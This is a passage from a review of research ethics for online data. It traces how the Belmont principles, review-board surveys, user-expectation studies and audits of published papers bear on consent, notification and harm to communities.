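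These overlaps count against the claim that the additions "go beyond the Belmont Report's recommendations", but less against the paper's narrower conclusion about interpretation. The commission said that other principles might be relevant and that people could use its principles to formulate more specific rules. It left the detail to others, so a shortage of detail for online research is a fault in the later rules.

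The history of consent supports this reading. According to Sedenberg and Hoffmann, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 stressed that consent must be voluntary because the experiments behind it had used captive people. At the National Institutes of Health in the 1950s, the emphasis moved to giving information and documenting it, partly because a lawyer wanted to protect the institution from liability. A signed form is therefore one of several ways to respect people. Karen Lebacqz, who had served on the Belmont commission, warned in 2005 that respect for persons was shrinking into a rule about informed consent. Sedenberg and Hoffmann conclude that even if nobody can get consent from millions of people, researchers must still find a way to respect them.

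### From what researchers do to what they should do

Shilton describes her method as using "descriptive ethics to suggest normative ethics", meaning that she studies what researchers believe and do to propose what they should do. A profession can agree on something wrong, however, and Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab accept this. They write that ethical principles "are not made by majority rule" and that ethicists, policymakers or the public may care about practices on which researchers disagree. Shilton treats agreement among researchers as a first step and says that outside deliberation is still needed.

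The reply is sound, but it means the percentages support a narrower conclusion. They show which norms researchers would probably accept, which is useful to anyone writing guidelines because a rule that most of a field rejects is hard to enforce. They don't show that those norms are right or sufficient, or that researchers follow them. Far fewer respondents regularly shared results than thought researchers should.

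Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab also judge which points of agreement matter. They recommend sharing results, but they never cite the similarly strong support for scraping forums as a reason to permit it. This is reasonable, but it means that they decide what becomes a norm based on their own ethical views rather than the level of agreement.

The commission had faced a similar question about how much to tell research subjects. It rejected the standard of what practitioners in a field usually disclose, because research happens "precisely when a common understanding does not exist". It suggested asking what a reasonable volunteer would need to know to decide whether to take part. By that test, the case for notifying people in online datasets depends on what those people need to know, and would be just as strong if only a third of researchers agreed with it.

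The respondents' agreement is partly a product of the questions. Some items came from the authors' review board and the AoIR guidelines, and many respondents had presumably seen this advice before. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab observe that support for deliberation matches the AoIR's emphasis, but they are partly comparing the guidelines with questions based on them.

The written answers are better evidence here, because respondents chose what to mention. The most prominent theme in these answers was protecting individuals, and many discussed consent or the balance of risk and benefit. Vitak and colleagues acknowledge that the answers show the continuing influence of the Belmont principles. Some respondents also volunteered the newer ideas. One computer scientist wrote "Inform your participants!" and added that researchers should do it better than standard review board forms do. But the paper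 does not report how many answers fell under each theme, so readers can't tell how common these unprompted views were.

### Adapting the principles to big data

Paxton, a psychologist, starts from many of the same problems but argues that the Belmont principles are broad enough for research in any medium. She would strengthen respect for persons by asking people to opt in. If an ethics board judges that impossible, researchers should let people opt out and remind them often that they can. Agreeing to a website's terms would not be enough, since only about 2 percent of users read them. For beneficence, she advises researchers to collect less data, because any stored data can leak. She also advises them to give participants more access to their own data and to what researchers make from it.

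Paxton's treatment of justice is closer to the commission's than the survey paper's is. She discusses Wang and Kosinski, who in 2018 used more than 35,000 photographs from dating profiles to build programs that guessed people's sexual orientation with 71 to 91 percent accuracy. Critics replied that the programs had probably picked up hairstyles or photo filters. Paxton objects that such tools could expose gay people who were never in the dataset, while offering them no obvious benefit. Her objection concerns who bears the burden of research, and a perfectly representative sample would not resolve it. She suggests that researchers consult advocacy groups about such risks.

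Paxton also recommends correcting unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. That requires knowing who is in the sample, which can conflict with collecting less data, as she recognises. She also advises researchers to ask people to opt in and to remind them that they may leave, which is hard for a researcher who has scraped ten million posts. Following this advice strictly would stop many such studies or make them depend on the platform's cooperation. Vitak and colleagues are more permissive and accept that requiring consent isn't reasonable for some open datasets.

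Despite its title, the survey paper takes a position close to Paxton's. Both keep the three Belmont principles and call for new guidance, which Paxton presents as an extension of Belmont. Even an adaptation can add to the principles. The Menlo Report of 2012, which applied them to research on information and communication technology, added a principle of respect for law and public interest that included transparency.

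Paxton herself lists questions the existing framework has not settled, including what counts as private, what counts as minimal risk and how to reconcile open data with participants' rights. She also worries that academics who analyse data a company has already collected can disclaim responsibility for how the company got it. She suggests that universities consider formal oversight of decisions to use such data. A more detailed interpretation of consent would not be enough here, because the Common Rule generally doesn't cover a company that collects data without federal support.

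## Later studies and how the paper has been used

The 2016 survey covered only researchers. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab then surveyed review boards, and Vitak and Shilton later surveyed users of a platform whose data researchers collect.

### Review boards

In 2017 Vitak, Shilton, Ashktorab and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 59 US review boards. Among respondents, 93 percent said online data raise ethical issues, but only 55 percent thought their board was well versed in the technical side of collecting such data, and 57 percent thought it had the expertise to keep up with new technology. These figures come from Evans's report on a federal workshop where Zimmer presented them.

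Most respondents saw no need for informed consent when researchers collect public data. This broadly matches the views of the researchers surveyed in 2015, 22 percent of whom thought consent was always necessary, but it doesn't fit one interviewee's complaint about "really extreme" boards. Respondents agreed less on which studies a board should examine. Proferes and Walker (2020), in *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, quote the survey's finding of "a lack of consensus among IRB staff about what should be reviewed".

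Zimmer and Chapman (2020) explored this disagreement in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*. Between November 2018 and July 2019, they collected 77 usable responses from members of US boards, who read up to 11 short research proposals and predicted how their own board would classify each one. A board can decide that a study is not human subjects research, exempt it from most requirements, give it an expedited review by one or a few members, or send it to the full board.

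| Proposal | Not human subjects | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy newspaper comments by hand, within the site's terms | 56.8% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Scrape newspaper comments, against the site's terms | 27.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Scrape tweets to predict risky drug use | 40.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Combine an open health forum with tweets to predict mental health | 26.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% | 36.6% |
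| Scrape dating photos through a fake profile | 6.5% | 4.3% | 21.7% | 67.4% |
| Ask Apple HealthKit users for their activity data, with consent | 0% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 9.1% |

Respondents mostly agreed about the last two proposals but disagreed sharply about the health forum. More than a quarter expected their board to decide that the forum study involved no human subjects, while more than a third expected a full review.

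Both newspaper proposals involve collecting usernames without telling the commenters, but far more respondents expected a full review for the one that would break the site's Terms of Service. The terms may not explain the whole gap, because the proposals also differ in purpose. One predicts elections from grouped comments, and the other studies individuals' political views. Some respondents who cited the terms as a key factor also disagreed with each other about how to classify the same proposal. Boards therefore seem as divided as researchers about how much weight to give a website's terms.

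Asking for consent can also bring a study more scrutiny. No respondent expected a board to find that the HealthKit study had no human subjects, but 40 percent expected this for the Twitter drug use study, which would analyse individuals without telling them. Only contact with people counts as an interaction. This gives researchers who want to avoid paperwork a reason not to contact anyone, which works against the transparency that Vitak and colleagues recommend.

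About 70 percent of respondents said their institution offered board members no training on the ethics of this kind of data, and 54 of 59 had no checklist or guidelines for it. Of the 77 respondents, 71 relied on the Common Rule and 61 on the Belmont Report, while only seven used the AoIR guidelines. People working from the same two documents expected different decisions on the same study, which is good support for the view that the usual interpretations are not specific enough. But each proposal drew only 40 to 46 answers, all from volunteers predicting a board's decision on their own, and a real board might settle some of these differences in discussion.

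The results also weaken the case for advising researchers to talk to their board before collecting any online data. Only a quarter of respondents thought their board's members knew the technical aspects well, so a researcher who follows this advice may get an answer from people who don't fully understand the method.

*Behind the Computer Screen* found the same division in interviews with ethics reviewers. One reviewer thought that a public post is "not confidential at all", while another wanted researchers to consider the user's "true original intent". In guidance from 2026, the CITI Program, which provides research ethics training, still describes the boundary between public information and human subjects research as unclear.

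### What users expect

In May and June 2019, Sarah Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton ran a factorial survey of 350 American Facebook users. The 2016 paper had suggested this method for later work. Each person read 35 short scenarios in which a computer had randomly combined details such as the researchers' field, the kind of post, the purpose and whether users would know about the study. For example, psychologists might collect a user's status updates to assess mental health without telling her. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them.

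Users' awareness of the study mattered most. Compared with telling people afterwards, asking for consent beforehand raised the appropriateness rating by 2.6 points and lowered concern by 2.2. Never telling them lowered appropriateness by 1.8 points and raised concern by 1.5. The published averages seem to contradict this, showing more concern about studies with prior consent than about those disclosed afterwards. The two rows of averages were probably swapped, since exchanging them brings the averages close to the estimates.

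These effects are small. Moving from no notice to prior consent raised appropriateness by about 4.4 points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations, and the average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton expected small effects, because the method is designed to pick up subtle differences. Rushed answers may also have obscured the effects. The average respondent finished the survey in under eight and a half minutes, which leaves about seven seconds for each of 70 ratings. The study's best-supported finding is the order of preference, with prior consent first, notice afterwards second and no notice last. This gives researchers who can't get consent a reason to notify people anyway.

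An earlier survey, which asked about consent directly, found much stronger reactions. In July 2016 Fiesler and Proferes recruited Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 268 whose main account was public. About 61 percent had not known that researchers use tweets, 43 percent believed that researchers were not allowed to use them without permission, and 65 percent said that researchers should not be able to do so.

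Most of these users did not object to research itself. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53 percent would agree, 14 percent would refuse and the rest said it would depend. Their discomfort also varied greatly with the details they had in mind:

| Use of a respondent's tweet | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| In a study, with no further details | 27% |
| Without informing the user at all | 67% |
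| With the user informed afterwards | 50% |
| Analysed along with millions of other tweets | 21% |
| Analysed along with a few dozen other tweets | 47% |
| After the user had deleted it | 64% |
| Quoted with the username | 56% |
| Quoted anonymously | 26% |

The jump from 27 to 67 percent is striking because respondents had already been told that researchers usually don't inform the people whose tweets they use. Many respondents seem to have objected only when a question drew their attention to this. A single percentage for how users feel about research is therefore of little use without the exact question.

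Users and researchers differ widely on consent, even allowing for the different wording of the questions. They agree more on sharing results. In the Twitter survey, 83 percent of respondents wanted to read the article from a study that used their tweet, and most researchers surveyed in 2015 thought they should share results.

Both groups of users had volunteered for paid online surveys, so they may be more tolerant of research than most people. Fiesler and Proferes also set aside 100 respondents whose main accounts were protected (visible only to approved followers), and they viewed research less favourably. Neither research team judges whether a study is ethical by users' preferences alone. For instance, a study of public officials may be worth doing even if the officials dislike it.

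Fiesler and Proferes also found that the written answers matched the three Belmont principles. Users wanted researchers to ask them first, protect them from embarrassment and, in some cases, pay them. Fiesler and Proferes concluded, as Vitak and colleagues had, that the principles were still highly relevant. The match is only modest evidence for this, though, because the principles are broad enough to cover most complaints a person might make about research.

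### A later survey of researchers

Proferes and Walker ran the later survey most similar to the 2015 one. They asked researchers who use public Twitter data what they do beyond their review board's requirements, and received 52 completed surveys. Among those who answered each question, 56.3 percent had at some point gone through ethics review for such data, 13.3 percent had sought consent when nobody required it, and 21.7 percent had informed users in some other way, such as by sending them the publication.

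Nobody can easily contact the writers of a million tweets, so Proferes and Walker also asked respondents whether they would use a tool to do it for them.

| Purpose of the tool | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify users before collecting data | 23.3% | 55.8% | 20.9% |
| Notify users after collecting data | 25.0% | 56.8% | 18.2% |
| Obtain consent before collecting data | 15.9% | 59.1% | 25.0% |
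| Share results with users | 65.9% | 31.8% | 2.3% |

Even with a tool that removed the obstacle of scale, many respondents worried that people would behave differently once they knew researchers were watching, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Others feared alarming users about harmless studies, or thought people had already consented by posting in public. One asked whether to also notify users when reading their tweets.

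Proferes and Walker reply that no study has systematically measured a Hawthorne effect on Twitter. They also see a tension in the argument, because a reminder should change little if users already know that researchers may use their tweets. If it would change a great deal, users did not know, and it is hard to claim that they had agreed. The reply works well against researchers who claim both that users have agreed and that a reminder would change their behavior. It is weaker against someone studying, say, how people argue about vaccines, because a person can know in general that tweets are public and still write more carefully after a message from a scientist.

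One respondent's national review board already required researchers to post a public explanation of their project and let users see and withdraw their data, following the EU's data protection law. Removing people on request, the most popular practice in the survey in 2015, had therefore become mandatory in at least one country.

The differences between these figures and those from 2015 cannot be read as a trend. In 2015, 35.6 percent of respondents said they had never used online data without consent, and a few years later only 13.3 percent had sought consent voluntarily. But many of the 2015 respondents worked with survey data, where consent is routine, while Proferes and Walker recruited researchers who used public tweets. The questions also differed, with one about using a hypothetical tool and another about whether researchers ought to share results. Both teams relied on volunteers, and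 the 13.3 percent is only six people out of 45. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6 and 26 percent.

### What published papers report

Surveys record what researchers say about themselves. Published papers are a useful check, although a paper can leave out precautions that its authors took.

*SoK* (2025), a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reviewed 601 papers spanning 16 years that used social media data to study security-related topics. Only 35 percent mentioned how the researchers had handled anonymization, availability or storage of the data. According to the research team's summary on Bentham's Gaze, *A Privacy Framework for Research Using Social Media Data*, 158 of the papers referred to anonymization. Of these, 57 used data that was not anonymized, and 17 used data from which someone could re-identify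 individuals.

In the 2015 survey, by contrast, almost everyone who defended using public data also said they anonymized it or avoided identifying people. The comparison is rough because the papers and the respondents come from different fields and years. Still, about three quarters of the papers don't mention anonymization, which a careful researcher would have good reason to describe.

Some of this gap is a failure to report reviews. Proferes and Walker point out that more than half of their respondents had gone through ethics review, while Zimmer and Proferes had earlier found that only 4 percent of published papers using Twitter data mentioned one. The first figure counts researchers and the second counts papers, and a researcher who has been through one review may have published ten papers. But the difference is large enough to suggest that papers understate how often review takes place.

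Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading computer security conferences of 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, but most of those were about topics such as proofs or system designs and involved no human subjects. Among the 116 papers that studied people, 102 discussed ethics and 99 mentioned a review board's approval, but only 64 mentioned informed consent. Boards normally require consent for interviews and experiments, so many authors who didn't mention it had probably obtained it and thought reporting the approval was enough.

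Across all the papers, 159 discussed balancing or reducing risks, 110 discussed confidentiality and 18 discussed fairness. The 2016 paper was also weakest on justice. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers and found a strong desire to act ethically but little consistency in the values they considered or the decisions they reached. This is close to the result of the 2015 survey, though the interviews took place a decade later and in a different field.

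Language-processing research has a similar gap between what is possible and what people do. *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (2026), a review of 203 papers, notes that few real-world systems use the available techniques for protecting privacy.

### Consent and deception in the Linux case

Sri Ramulu and colleagues discuss a study that deceived people without anyone treating them as research subjects. Researchers experimented on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to test whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. The developers had not consented, and the researchers had not realised that they were enrolling human participants. Peer reviewers advised the researchers to contact their review board, which decided that the work was not human subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted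 the paper, but the researchers withdrew it.

The Linux experiment is a reason not to rely on a board's decision alone. The researchers were studying a process that depends on people's judgement, and the developers spent time on the experiment without having agreed to. Most of the 2015 respondents who accepted deception required consent, minimal risk or both. The Linux researchers did not get consent, and the experiment's risk is debatable.

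Security conferences responded by setting up their own ethics committees, and USENIX Security began requiring every submission to discuss ethics. Peer review still comes late, as Shilton had objected, but knowing that they will have to explain themselves can influence researchers earlier.

### Harm to communities

The Linux experiment also damaged relations between researchers and a whole community. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Individual* that existing rules protect individual subjects fairly well but were never designed for this kind of harm. They held nine workshops with members and organisers of four online communities: Wikipedia, the history forum r/AskHistorians, CaringBridge (where patients and their carers post health updates) and InTheRooms (a site for people recovering from addiction).

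Participants judged research mainly by whether it helped or hindered the purpose of their community. A study could hinder a recovery group, for example, if members stopped speaking openly because they thought a researcher was present. The workshops also showed that communities often rely on a few people to protect them from harmful studies. Each new request from a researcher takes up some of those people's time, which no assessment of risk to individuals would include.

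Zent and colleagues propose that researchers learn a community's norms, follow its rules, help sustain its resources and give something back. Their advice is more specific than the 2016 advice to respect the norms of a setting, because a researcher can ask the organisers what the norms are. It also depends less on the researcher's own circumstances than the Golden Rule does. But the four communities had all dealt with researchers before and were willing to work with them. The framework offers much less help with a group that wants no research at all, and Zent and colleagues say it suits studies whose aims fit the community's values.

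### How later work used the paper

By June 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 142 citations of the 2016 paper. Later authors cite it mostly for its finding that researchers do not agree on norms, and less often for its proposed additions to the Belmont principles.

Some of these citations go beyond what the survey found. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton cite the paper as evidence of disagreement over what counts as public content and over when computational research becomes human subjects research. The written answers from 2015 support the first point well, but the 2017 survey of boards is better evidence for the second. Fiesler and Proferes accurately cite the paper for disagreement over how to treat the people in a dataset. They also cite it, alongside another source, for the claim that many review boards consider public data outside their remit, which a survey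 of researchers can support only indirectly. They based some of their questions to Twitter users on the points of tension the paper had identified.

Neither of these papers criticises the survey's sample, statistics or argument. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the methods are sound, because the survey's authors or their collaborators wrote both papers. Proferes worked with the Maryland team on the 2017 survey, and Fiesler has written with Vitak and Shilton.

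Vitak and Shilton continued the work in PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research). Zimmer, who also takes part in the project, defines pervasive data as rich personal information that people generate through digital interaction and that researchers can analyse by computer. According to PERVADE's *Data Ethics Regulators*, the team's work on review boards was to include an online tool to help researchers and boards predict the risks of a dataset. The tool could supply some of the detail that the 2016 paper found missing, if its predictions are based on evidence about actual harm.

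Vitak's *papers by topic* lists later work by the group. In 2021 Shilton, Vitak, Zimmer and five colleagues published a manifesto for trustworthy research with pervasive data. Its themes were awareness and power. A 2023 study extended the group's questions about users' expectations from Facebook to several platforms. Vitak, Fiesler and Zimmer helped organise open discussions of research ethics at computing conferences in 2022 and 2023, which put into practice the 2016 paper's advice to deliberate with colleagues.

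Jacob Metcalf, working with Shilton, led a PERVADE study of the internal ethics reviews that companies such as Microsoft and Facebook had begun to describe. The study examines how far companies have adopted the values of the Belmont Report and the Common Rule, and whether university boards could learn from their methods. Companies decide what to publish about these reviews, so documents and interviews may reveal more about companies' stated standards than about the studies they turn down.
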